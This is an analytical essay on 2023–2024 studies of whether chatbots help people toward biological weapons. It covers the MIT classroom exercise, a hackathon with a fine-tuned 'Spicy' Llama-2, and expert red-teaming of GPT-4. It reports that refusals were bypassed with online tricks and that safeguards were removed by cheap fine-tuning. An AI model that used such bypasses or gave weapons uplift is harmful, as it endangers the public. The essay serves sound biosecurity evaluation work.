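# How 2023 warnings and classroom studies made AI-enabled bioweapons a headline risk

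## What was claimed in 2023 and what evidence could test it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, including scientific papers, and answer questions. In 2023, researchers, company executives and politicians warned that these systems could soon help people build biological weapons, which use disease-causing organisms or toxins to do harm. Much of the concern was about people without scientific training, because a chatbot can explain specialist material to anyone who asks.

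Governments and AI developers acted on the warning quickly. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, raised it before a summit on AI safety in November 2023, and the leaders who attended echoed it in a declaration (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). A US executive order from around the same time included a plan to study the problem. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that many AI developers also committed to testing what their models could do in biology.

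By the end of 2023, nobody had published an experiment that gave a chatbot to some people, withheld it from others and compared how they did. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported one on 31 January 2024 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It could point to only one earlier comparison, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024). RAND, a US policy research organisation, had announced that study six days before OpenAI's report, in a newsletter headed *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

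*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour classroom exercise at MIT that had no comparison group. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gave an overview without experiments and left open how much better chatbots were than search engines. Of the material published in 2023, the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-4 model, came closest to a comparison. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines and finished sooner with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or a table of times.

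| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card, with a section on weapons |
| June 2023 | Soice and colleagues report the MIT classroom exercise |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns the US Senate of a substantial biological risk within two to three years |
| September 2023 | Eight more AI companies join voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
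| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs the executive order on AI |
| November 2023 | Leaders at the UK summit sign their declaration |
| 25 January 2024 | RAND announces the first comparative results: no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model |
| 31 January 2024 | OpenAI reports small gains from GPT-4 among 100 participants, none statistically significant |

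### Four different claims

The claim that AI helps people make biological weapons can mean at least four things: that a chatbot can output dangerous facts, that it can deliver them more usefully than a search engine, that it can help a novice succeed in a laboratory, or that it can raise the chance of an attack. People on both sides of the debate often moved from one of these claims to another without new evidence.

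Showing that a chatbot can output dangerous facts takes the least work, since it requires only a transcript and an expert to check its accuracy. Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output or behaviour from a model, produces such transcripts. Mouton and colleagues call picking out problematic answers in particular scenarios "anecdotal" and contrast it with evaluations that quantify the risk. A transcript also doesn't show whether the person asking could have found the same information in a library.

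Outsiders can rarely check the transcripts, so they have to take the testers' judgement on trust. Withholding them is a sensible precaution, because a convincing demonstration of a dangerous answer is an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), noted that OpenAI printed sample prompts and answers on disinformation and hate speech but few on weapons. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with that part of the testing, explained that the company wanted to inform well-meaning readers without informing malicious ones. OpenAI withheld the full task list and marking scheme of its 2024 experiment for the same reason.

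Uplift is how much using AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. To measure it, researchers need a baseline, which is what people achieve with the resources they already have, usually internet search. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI, so experimenters compare groups. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave a random half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet, and had experts grade the answers without knowing who had used the model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that early comparisons of this type had no group with a chatbot but no internet. They therefore measure what a chatbot adds to search, and provide little evidence about a chatbot on its own.

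Uplift figures also need careful reading. Righetti supposes that about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could make a virus in a laboratory, and considers a future AI system that raises the share to 11%. That change can correctly be described as a rise of ten percentage points or an elevenfold increase. A study may have more than one figure to report. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared expert ratings of a control group and a group with AI. Ratings for scientific accuracy and practical planning often did not change together. For chemical weapons, the study detected no scientific uplift, but the uplift in revising the operational side of existing plans came close to its threshold for concern.

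A written test can't settle whether a chatbot helps a novice succeed in a laboratory, because laboratory work is physical. Much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Sandbrink gave the example of how to hold a pipette, and said it was an open question how much such knowledge matters in biological research. Direct evidence would come from comparing people who do laboratory work with AI to people who do it without. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot of this design, in which participants attempted a complex but common procedure with either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone. In the paper, "real uplift" means only gains in laboratory work, not gains in knowledge. Even a large trial would involve some extrapolation, because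 researchers have to substitute a harmless procedure for a dangerous one.

No experiment can directly measure the chance of an attack. Biological attacks are too rare for a before-and-after count. Mouton and colleagues cite a database with 36 of them among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The chance therefore has to be estimated with a model. Righetti's model has six parameters. It starts with the number of people of a given type, takes the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and removes those whom the authorities would catch or something else would stop. It then multiplies by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The last parameter is the number of deaths. A controlled trial can test only the share who could make a virus, and only by proxy. Estimates of intent have to come from case studies, surveys and judgement.

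The result depends heavily on that judgement. Righetti estimates that if AI added ten percentage points to the share of graduates who can make a virus, and also helped with operational planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further safeguards. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower figure and 0.15% to 13% for the higher. Each range is far wider than the sevenfold gap between the central estimates, although the two scenarios share much of the uncertainty.

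Some conclusions went further than the evidence. Soice and colleagues made a claim about what untrained people could carry out, but their evidence was the answers that three groups of students got from chatbots. They concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies such agents. According to Walsh (2024), RAND went too far in the other direction when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because its study had tested only whether people could write a better plan. He thought OpenAI's summary might also overstate its results, since the participants in its study had only looked for information.

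### Substitution and blockers

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn proposed two tests for such claims in *Propaganda or Science*, a review of the biological evidence behind one policy paper on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The substitution test requires evidence that a language model can or will provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. 1a3orn gives the example of gunpowder, which a chatbot might as well explain if an encyclopedia already does. The blocker test requires evidence that lacking this information is a real obstacle. 1a3orn compares this with atomic bombs, where the main barrier is probably access to refined uranium, so controlling uranium does more good than censoring physics textbooks.

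Most of the argument over substitution is about the word "easily". A virologist may find in ten minutes what a novice would never think to look for, so whether information is easily available depends on who is looking. Researchers behind a later chatbot exercise, whom 1a3orn quotes, argued that people use chatbots for things they could have looked up because chatbots simplify the material and save them from searching many pages, and that this ease affects behaviour. 1a3orn answered that someone could have written the same sentence about search engines when the alternative was printed journals, and few would accept it as grounds for banning search. This is a fair reply on the question of a ban, but it doesn't show that the extra ease is small, which only a comparison against a baseline can do.

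The choice of baseline also matters. 1a3orn asks whether a reported advantage over the internet would remain if the control group also had biology textbooks or subscriptions to academic journals. A reader who replied to *Propaganda or Science* argued that AI will probably help with weapons because it helps with most things, as do paper and electric light, so the telling evidence would be that AI helps with weapons more than with everything else. Another reply proposed asking whether a class of models improves attack more than defence. Both replies raise questions about what policy should be, which come up only once someone has shown that there is some uplift.

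On the blocker test, 1a3orn calculates that if other obstacles make up 99.9% of the difficulty of producing a weapon, and missing knowledge 0.1%, a language model can remove only that 0.1%. The conclusion follows, but the calculation assumes that the difficulties add up. In a project where every step has to succeed, the steps' chances of success multiply.

### Multiplying the steps

A hypothetical project has four steps and fails if any step fails. The percentages below are invented and do not describe any real weapon or group.

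| Invented chance of success | If laboratory work is hardest | If information is hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding the information | 80% | 2% |
| Obtaining materials and equipment | 50% | 50% |
| Doing the laboratory work | 2% | 80% |
| Carrying out the plan undetected | 25% | 25% |
| **All four steps** | **0.2%** | **0.2%** |
| **All four steps, with perfect information** | **0.25%** | **10%** |

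If laboratory work is the hardest step, the calculation is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.002, or one chance in 500. If a chatbot then makes the information step certain, the 0.80 becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.0025, or one chance in 400. If getting the information is the hardest step instead, making it certain replaces 0.02 with 1 and raises the product from one chance in 500 to one in ten.

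Raising one step's chance of success from p to q multiplies the overall chance by q/p, whatever the other steps are. Since q cannot exceed 1, the largest possible increase is a factor of 1/p. That limit is 1.25 for information people already find 80% of the time and 50 for information they find 2% of the time. Both columns start from the same 0.2%, so the rarity of past successes is not enough to show which column is closer to the truth without knowing why attempts failed.

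A chatbot that also helped with laboratory work would change the first column much more. If it supplied perfect information and raised the laboratory step from 2% to 6% by helping a novice find out why an experiment had failed, the overall chance would be 0.75%, nearly four times the starting figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this reasoning to current models. It places the tightest limits at the physical stages and those that need tacit knowledge, and concludes that large gains in information may change the real risk little without gains at the later stages.

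Mouton and colleagues had judges rate each attack plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. They combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of the product, in which a high rating makes up for less of a low one than it would in an ordinary average. One plan scored 1.25 on biology and 4.50 on operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

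The table leaves out that people can try again after a failure. It also treats the steps as independent, but better information may lead someone to choose a different plan that avoids the hardest step or gives it to somebody else. Finally, the table describes a single attempt, while the chance of an attack also depends on how many people try. Sandbrink argued that an AI laboratory assistant might raise that number simply by making the work look achievable. With the invented figures, 100 attempts at 0.2% give an expected 0.2 successes. Perfect information in the first column raises this to 0.25, while doubling the number of attempts, with no improvement in anyone's skill or knowledge, raises it to 0.4.

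## Classroom and hackathon exercises without a comparison group

### The MIT classroom exercise

In an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future, Soice and colleagues asked the class to find out whether chatbots would help people without scientific training cause a pandemic. Nine to twelve students and instructors who weren't scientists worked in three groups of three or four. Nobody with graduate-level training in the sciences took part.

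Each group had one hour and a single computer on which to use the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and several open-source models. Participants could also use ordinary search engines on their own devices. At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found and how much effort it had put into wording its questions to get the answers. The paper is based entirely on those reports. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the study, drafted the paper with help from GPT-4.

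When the students asked about likely causes of future pandemics, they got four candidate viruses, including those behind smallpox and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Two of the four came up in all three groups, and the other two came up in one group each. The students then got references to published laboratory methods, a general account of how researchers obtain viruses and equipment, and information about companies that make DNA to order and the checks they carry out. One group also learned that people who lack the skills for a procedure can pay an outside laboratory to do it.

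Soice and colleagues thought most of these answers were sound. They wrote that specialists count the four viruses among the most threatening and that an expert would have picked out the same papers. They also noticed that the chatbots left out an important requirement that makes one of the viruses harder to produce. The students ran out of time before they could ask for guidance through a laboratory procedure, so the exercise didn't test how well the chatbots could provide it.

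The chatbots rarely refused to answer, although developers had trained some of them to withhold harmful information. This training mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The chatbots answered most questions freely, occasionally adding a reminder not to misuse the information. Two groups got past the refusals they met with tricks that were easy to find online, and the third group met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that this kind of training was inadequate. This is the paper's best-supported conclusion, because observed failures are enough to show that a safeguard can fail, regardless of what the students could have found with a search engine. The failure rate is harder to estimate because nobody counted the failures.

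### A forecast with a condition attached

In the abstract, Soice and colleagues forecast wide access, even for people with little or no laboratory training, but later in the paper they write that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". In the methods section, they call their work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

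The two positions are compatible only because of the condition in the abstract that someone must first credibly identify an agent capable of causing a pandemic. Soice and colleagues explain that the chatbots fell short mainly because the public literature does not contain a good candidate. Smallpox would certainly spread, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists. The other viruses would probably fail to cause a pandemic because many people already have some immunity or because they don't spread easily enough from person to person. In their view, scientists are almost certain to find or design something worse eventually, and will probably publish it. Chatbots would then give the same help with the new virus as they gave with the old ones in the classroom.

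This forecast is about virology as well as chatbots, and the exercise did not test the pace of discovery or scientists' publishing habits. The forecast also assumes that what the chatbots did in the classroom would be enough. Soice and colleagues describe students using chatbots to work through "identifying and acquiring" known viruses. The students identified viruses but did not acquire anything, and nobody checked whether a person following the chatbots' answers could have done so.

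*Another AI threat* (Axios, 2023) reported the hour and the four viruses within days. People who read about the exercise in the press were more likely to remember those details than the condition.

### What the classroom could not show

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the chatbots contributed to the result. A group with search engines and no chatbots might have found the same four viruses in an hour, two of them, or nothing useful. The exercise is compatible with all three outcomes, and each would support a different conclusion about uplift. The chatbots' contribution is even harder to isolate because participants could also run ordinary searches, and Bing's chatbot itself drew on web search. Since the paper doesn't identify which chatbot gave which answer, readers can't tell whether GPT-4, then the most capable of the chatbots used, was needed for any of the results.

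1a3orn complained in *Propaganda or Science* that Soice and colleagues never discuss how much of the information an uninformed person could have found online. The blogger tried a handful of searches and found all four viruses and many more, plus information about which DNA companies screen their orders. The searches are a useful check on whether the information was available, but 1a3orn had already read the paper and, unlike the students, knew what to search for.

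Adding three groups that used only search engines would have been easy, but it wouldn't have settled much. Suppose that chatbots make no difference and that three of the six groups would have succeeded with either tool. There are 20 ways to choose three groups out of six, so random assignment would give chatbots to all three successful groups one time in 20. Even if every chatbot group succeeded and every search group failed, the result would therefore only just reach the 5% level that researchers commonly use, and only in a test that looks for a benefit and ignores harm. More likely, all six groups would have found something. The comparison would then depend on how complete and accurate their findings were and how long they took, and the MIT class did not record any of this in a form that anyone could score.

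The students had also heard experts discuss biological risk in earlier lectures, so they knew that people might cause a pandemic deliberately and had some idea of what mattered. Much of the skill in using a chatbot is knowing what to ask next, and a person who had never thought about the subject might have stopped after the first answer. A comparison group from the same class would have removed this advantage from the estimate of uplift, because both groups would have shared it. But the students, whom Soice and colleagues describe as highly intelligent, would still not have been typical of the untrained public.

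Nobody did any laboratory work either, so the exercise can't show that the information was usable. Soice and colleagues argued that published instructions are already so detailed that a novice would need little extra guidance. But Nazish Jeffery, a bioeconomy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, told the news service Science|Business that an average person lacks the laboratory know-how to put such information into practice and needs several years to acquire it. The hour-long exercise at MIT provides no evidence favoring either view over the other.

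The exercise may also have tested the wrong people. Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who develops AI tools for biology, told Science|Business that he was less concerned about high school students than about scientists with doctorates who could use chatbots to enter fields that had been closed to them. If Crook is right, most of the danger comes from the kind of people the exercise left out. A chatbot might help a trained chemist a good deal but add little for a beginner who can't use its answers. It might also add little for the chemist, who already knows how to read a scientific paper. To find out, an experiment would have to recruit both kinds of people and report their results separately.

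### Publishing anyway, and three proposals

Soice and colleagues knew the evidence was thin, but they considered the results worrying enough to publish and wanted others to fix the weakness they had found. They thought the risk of revealing it was tolerable because the viruses people could obtain would be unlikely to cause a pandemic, even if someone released one on purpose.

A calculation elsewhere in the paper weakens that reassurance. The researchers estimate that releasing the 1918 influenza virus would kill a million people in expectation, even if it had only a 5% chance of causing a pandemic and its fatality rate among those infected were a tenth of what it was historically. That implies 20 million deaths if the pandemic happens. The estimate doesn't contradict the reassurance, because a 5% chance is low, but a reader who takes it seriously will want a better reason for calling the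 risk tolerable than that the pandemic probably wouldn't happen. It would have been a stronger argument that the paper itself adds very little to what an attacker could already find, but the researchers would have needed a baseline to make it.

One of their three proposals was that outside experts in catastrophic biological risk should test every new language model larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, before its public release. In 2023 Science|Business found no independent body that checked the companies' work in this way. The proposal doesn't specify what the testers should measure. Testers who only looked for alarming answers would repeat the classroom exercise with better records. They would learn whether the safeguards hold, but not whether releasing the model adds to what people can already do.

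Soice and colleagues also recommended that developers remove the most dangerous publications from their training data, because a model can't reveal or reason with information it never had. On a preliminary assessment, they thought that removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They accepted that the models would then be less useful in the affected fields, mainly virology, but considered this a minor loss because any scientific benefits there were still distant.

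They did not test the idea, which would require training two otherwise similar models, one with the papers and one without, and comparing what people could do with each. The benefit would shrink if a chatbot could search the web, as Bing's already could, because it could then read papers left out of its training text. The proposal also assumes that biologists can list the dangerous papers without the list itself becoming an information hazard.

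The third proposal was universal DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA would check every order. Outside laboratories and automated "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers, would check the samples customers send them. Soice and colleagues noted that experts had known since 2006 how important screening was and that many companies still did not do it.

Screening has an advantage over the other two measures however good or bad the MIT evidence is. It controls access to a physical ingredient, so it works the same way whether a person learned what to order from a chatbot, a search engine or a university course. Someone who rejects everything the paper says about chatbots can still support screening. Testing models and removing training data are worthwhile only to the extent that chatbots add to what people can learn elsewhere.

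### The hackathon with an open-weight model

Testing an open-weight model before release can't ensure that it stays safe, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it. Esvelt told Science|Business that people would remove any safeguard within days of a large model's release. In October 2023, he and several colleagues, some of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested this and reported the results in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal and colleagues, 2023).

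The model was Llama-2-70B, which Meta had released earlier that year. The researchers used both the ordinary version and a modified version they called "Spicy". They made Spicy by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can undo a model's earlier training to refuse requests. According to Gopal and colleagues, removing the safeguards this way cost about $200, and a further round of fine-tuning on virology material cost about $20 more.

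Seventeen people with college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology then spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. They had to make their pretended bad intentions as obvious as possible, so that working safeguards should trigger a refusal. Each participant questioned both versions of the model, used either reply to choose the next question, and searched the web for papers and other material that the models could not supply directly.

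The researchers had privately used published sources to work out several routes to the virus and list what a person would need to know at each step. They compared the participants' chat logs with this list. When participants had missed an item, the researchers asked the modified model about it themselves to see whether it could have provided the information.

The ordinary model usually refused, and the modified one usually answered. None of the 17 participants gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came close. Gopal and colleagues put the result more strongly in the abstract, writing that the modified model gave "some participants" nearly all of the key information. The model also invented facts and references, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time. In the researchers' own tests, it could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour if the user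 could spot and ignore the wrong answers. One critic pointed out that doing so already takes some expertise.

| | MIT classroom exercise | Hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 to 12 non-scientists | 17 people with college to graduate knowledge of biology |
| Time | One hour | One to three hours |
| Models | GPT-4 and several other chatbots | Llama-2-70B, ordinary and modified |
| Web search | Allowed | Allowed |
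| Group with web search only | None | None |
| Record | The groups' own reports | Chat logs, marked against a checklist |
| Laboratory work | None | None |
| Result | Four candidate viruses and general routes to obtaining them | Nobody gathered enough information, one person came close |

The hackathon was better documented than the classroom exercise, and its checklist gave a fixed definition of success. The researchers weakened that advantage by filling the gaps with their own questions. Because they knew the answers, their questions tested what the model contains rather than what a less expert person could get out of it. Only the participants' own logs are evidence of how much such a person would learn.

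The failure of all 17 participants is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If they had been a random sample from a population with a 16% success rate, all 17 would still fail about once in 20 times. The hackathon therefore can't rule out a 16% success rate at the usual level of confidence, even for a task that only involved collecting information. Nor can it distinguish a 1% rate from a 5% rate, a difference that would matter a great deal among thousands of users.

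### The missing search group

Critics immediately objected that the hackathon had no group with web search alone. The researchers had built the checklist from public sources, so experts could clearly find the information without a model, but the hackathon did not test whether people like the participants could. It did compare the ordinary model with the modified one, but every participant used both. That design can show how fine-tuning affects refusals, but not how much a model helps a person.

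A SecureBio employee made a similar point on a personal blog. *Public Weights?* (2023) describes the paper as split between two messages: that publishing a model's weights lets others remove its safeguards, and that models without safeguards already help people get the information needed to cause a pandemic. The blogger thought that Gopal and colleagues had demonstrated the removal of safeguards pretty well, but that they could have shown that a model would and could answer simply by asking it. On this view, a hackathon with volunteers makes sense only as a test of whether the answers help people, and that test required a group without a language model.

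The blogger guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, because the relevant information is scattered and a chatbot can pull it together. A prediction market, where people bet on the answer to a question, put the chance of this at only 17%. Neither forecast is evidence of how the group would have done, but their disagreement shows how little the published results had settled about the missing comparison.

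*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses the term "marginal risk" for the missing quantity, which is the extra danger from misuse of an open model beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already make possible. The paper covers biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and other kinds of misuse, and finds that past studies mostly failed to assess marginal risk clearly.

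On this definition, an open-weight model needs two baselines, a group that has only the web and a group that uses a closed model with its safeguards in place. The second is needed because a would-be attacker who can't download a model may still be able to use a closed one. A closed model might refuse an openly malicious request but still answer the ordinary biology questions behind it. The hackathon participants stated their bad intentions, as the researchers had told them to, so the refusals of the ordinary Llama-2 show how well safeguards work against a careless attacker. They provide little evidence about an attacker who hides the purpose of a question.

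### The authors' concession

One of the authors replied publicly to 1a3orn, without claiming to speak for the whole team. The author agreed that a control group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the paper does not establish that open models of the day significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team had discussed a control group before the hackathon and decided against it, but the author did not explain why. When the author replied, the team was considering running one afterward.

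In a separate discussion, one of the paper's authors wrote that Llama-2 was probably more useful than a search engine for planning, but was quite uncertain because the model also misled people and invented key details. The author added that a controlled study like the one then under way at RAND could help settle the question.

Their main reply was that critics had misunderstood the claim, which was about future models that would be more capable and make fewer mistakes. The authors accepted that they had not made this clear enough. They revised the text within days, and the abstract's warning about releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models" became one about "future, more capable foundation models". They kept the conclusion's confident claim that releasing such weights "will trigger" the spread of what people need to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer has safeguarded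 the model.

For that conclusion to hold, people must be able to remove the safeguards of future models as cheaply as they removed those of Llama-2, the models must be good enough to guide a novice through the task, and that guidance must let the novice do something dangerous that they could not do without it. The hackathon supports only the first condition, and only for one model. For the other two, Gopal and colleagues rely on the general progress of AI and on a comparison with teaching. They reason that if a tutor with expertise in many fields can make honest biologists more productive, it can presumably help dishonest ones too.

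1a3orn concluded that, if this was the claim, the experiment was hardly relevant to it. Showing that a current model can deliver information somewhat less reliably than Google gives no reason to think that a future model will deliver it with dangerous ease. The author who had replied called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and said that the team might have made the same case without a hackathon. But people outside the field, especially policymakers, often struggle to see how a chatbot could help a non-expert, and the author thought a report of tests by experts alone would have made the point less clearly.

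That is an honest explanation for staging a demonstration, and demonstrations can be useful. But it also means the volunteers served partly to illustrate something the researchers already believed. Testing one model at one level of ability can't show a trend. To support a forecast, the researchers could have given the same checklist to people using a weaker model, a stronger model and no model, then checked whether the gap between those with and without a model widened as the models improved.

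Extending the argument to future models is still reasonable, and the lack of a result for Llama-2 doesn't refute it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if each new model is judged only by what it adds to existing technology, every step may look minor while the total grows, until a developer releases something unacceptably dangerous without noticing. As an invented example, if each of ten releases made success 10% more likely than the release before it, none would cause much alarm, but together they would multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. The report's remedy is to decide first how much risk is tolerable and hold every release to that fixed standard. People with web search and no AI would be a natural fixed baseline, so the missing comparison group matters more to an argument about future models than to one about Llama-2.

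### Where the two sides still disagreed

Once the lack of a control group was conceded, the argument moved to what a good AI tutor would change. The author who had replied to 1a3orn recalled being new to a synthetic biology laboratory and having questions mostly about which method to use to check whether a step had worked, and seldom about how to hold a pipette. A newcomer would ask a senior student such questions, and the author thought a chatbot could now answer many of them. The author also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next three to ten years. If not, they should explain why weapons would be the exception.

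One reader objected that if the danger lies in innocent questions about laboratory work, closed models are dangerous too, because they will answer anyone who asks such questions. The reader guessed that people could phrase more than 80% of the relevant questions innocently. Keeping weights private would then do little good, and a consistent policy would have to stop chatbots from helping with biology altogether. The authors did not want that, and preferred checks on who uses a closed model, together with safeguards against the most dangerous topics.

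The strength of this objection depends on how much answers to openly dangerous questions help someone who already has good answers to the innocent ones. Neither side measured this. If those answers help a lot, a closed model's refusals withhold something valuable that a modified open model would provide. If they help little, open and closed models are about equally dangerous or equally harmless, and the debate over weights is a distraction. An experiment could measure the difference by giving one group a model that answers everything and another the same model with its refusals intact, and letting both groups hide their intentions.

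A smaller dispute concerned the model's extra training in virology. Critics of the paper's first version said that Gopal and colleagues had trained the model on openly available papers and then blamed it for knowing what was in them. The researchers wrote in the revised version that this training did not appear to have changed the model's overall performance. 1a3orn objected that they reported no experiment comparing the model with and without the training, so readers could not check their claim.

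1a3orn pointed out that, if the statement is true, outsiders may not be able to restore virology by fine-tuning when a developer leaves it out of a model's training. The developer could then release the weights safely. That would support the proposal from the MIT classroom exercise to remove dangerous papers and weaken the case against open weights. But a failed $20 attempt is poor evidence about what a determined group could do with more money and better data.

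1a3orn's most serious charge was about the studies' design. A study without a control group can show that participants found alarming information, or less of it than expected, but it can't show that chatbots add nothing to the danger, because that requires a comparison. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from AI, paid for the hackathon and had also given SecureBio about $1.4 million. 1a3orn suggested that either the missing control group was an unfortunate oversight in research the foundation had funded out of real curiosity, or the foundation was getting the footnotes it wanted for a policy it already favoured. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that a number of AI researchers shared the essay on social media.

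The criticism of the design is sound, and the authors largely accepted it. The suspicion about their motives has much less support. A reader who worked for another organisation with the same funder could recall only one project for which the foundation had asked for research on a specific topic. The researchers' admission that nobody at the hackathon gathered enough information also counts against the idea that they would publish only what a funder wanted to hear.

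Secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. Gopal and colleagues withheld the detailed chat logs as an information hazard, but offered to consider requests case by case from readers with a legitimate interest. A SecureBio employee added that people in this field often base their views partly on evidence they consider too dangerous to share. 1a3orn accepted that this was a real difficulty but thought it placed a heavier duty on anyone asking for new laws. In 1a3orn's view, such researchers should invite trusted opponents to work with them, pay them for their time, and state in advance what result would change their own minds.

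### Liability for released weights

Gopal and colleagues asked for new laws, but not a ban. They proposed that a developer that releases a model's weights, or fails to protect them from theft, should be liable for a catastrophe to which the model contributes, regardless of who causes it. The rule would apply only above a set number of casualties or amount of economic damage, and only if the developer could have foreseen the catastrophe. They modelled the rule on nuclear power, where a plant's owner is responsible for the damage it causes regardless of fault. They feared that without such a rule, the law would hold responsible only the unknown person who removed the safeguards.

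Developers would also have to buy insurance against such a catastrophe. The premium would depend on what the model could do in biology, and developers would hire outside evaluators to lower it by reducing the insurers' uncertainty. A model that offered no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. The author who had answered 1a3orn presented this as a modest alternative to prohibition. One reader replied that the proposal amounted to a ban, and that a similar rule for open-source software in 1995 would have prevented nearly all of it from appearing.

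Whether an insurance requirement would work as a ban depends on the premiums, which would depend on measurements that did not exist in 2023. An insurer could learn from the hackathon that people can strip a model of its safeguards for $200. To price the risk, the insurer would also need to know how much more likely an attacker would be to cause a catastrophe with the model than with only a search engine.

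## Expert tests whose details stayed private

OpenAI and Anthropic also had specialists test versions of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) that had weaker safeguards than the public versions. Both companies published the specialists' conclusions but little about how the specialists reached them.

### What OpenAI's testers reported

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4. More than 50 eventually took part, from fields ranging from chemistry and biological risk to law and education. OpenAI described their work in the system card, published the following March with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its account of the dangers often refers to GPT-4-early, a version with minimal safeguards. In the examples OpenAI printed, the released version mostly refused harmful requests that GPT-4-early had answered.

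The pages on weapons cover nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons together, so only a few findings are about biology alone. The testers reported that the model readily re-engineered some biochemical compounds already described online, including harmful ones. It could also identify mutations that alter a microbe's ability to cause disease. OpenAI did not say whether these mutations were already in the scientific literature. The testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances.

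They also thought an attacker might benefit from the model's feedback on plans for obtaining materials. But many answers were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained errors that could delay or ruin a project. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and requests for multi-step instructions, which a novice would need most, were more likely to produce vague or inaccurate answers.

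OpenAI's main conclusion was that GPT-4's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" was a key driver of risk, because the model saved people research time and explained what it found in terms a non-expert could follow. OpenAI based this on testers' comparison of the model with search engines, and it reported that the largest time savings came with no loss of accuracy.

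The testers chose the questions for this comparison themselves. OpenAI did not say whether the same person tried a question with both tools or which tool came first. The order matters because people answer a question faster the second time. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that nobody had rigorously tested the speed of GPT-4 against other methods. GPT-4 may well have saved the testers time, but readers of the system card can't tell how much or how often.

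OpenAI also concluded that the model's information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. That is plausible, because they have the most to learn, but the testers were specialists who knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer. A novice might save more time than they did, or lose time by following an error that an expert would have spotted.

John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told the Bulletin that he did not know whether research was the biggest obstacle to obtaining such weapons, though he found the time saved more worrying. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks said the model did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after acquiring materials. OpenAI likewise wrote in the system card that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to make a weapon, since an attacker would also need equipment and materials that are often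 hard to get.

One tester, Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was willing to describe her impressions. She spent about ten hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked the safety features. She found its detailed, procedural answers slightly novel but not alarming, and thought the testing was worthwhile mainly as exploration. Her own work covered disinformation, hacking and the poisoning of military data, so her lack of alarm is weak evidence about biological risks.

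OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Specialists in biological risk look for biological risk, so the system card cannot show that biology was more dangerous than a subject for which OpenAI recruited no experts.

### Anthropic's project with Gryphon Scientific

Anthropic's tests were longer and focused on biology. The company hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm that had begun working with AI developers in February 2023. Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* on 26 July 2023, after spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, testing whether its model would produce harmful biological information.

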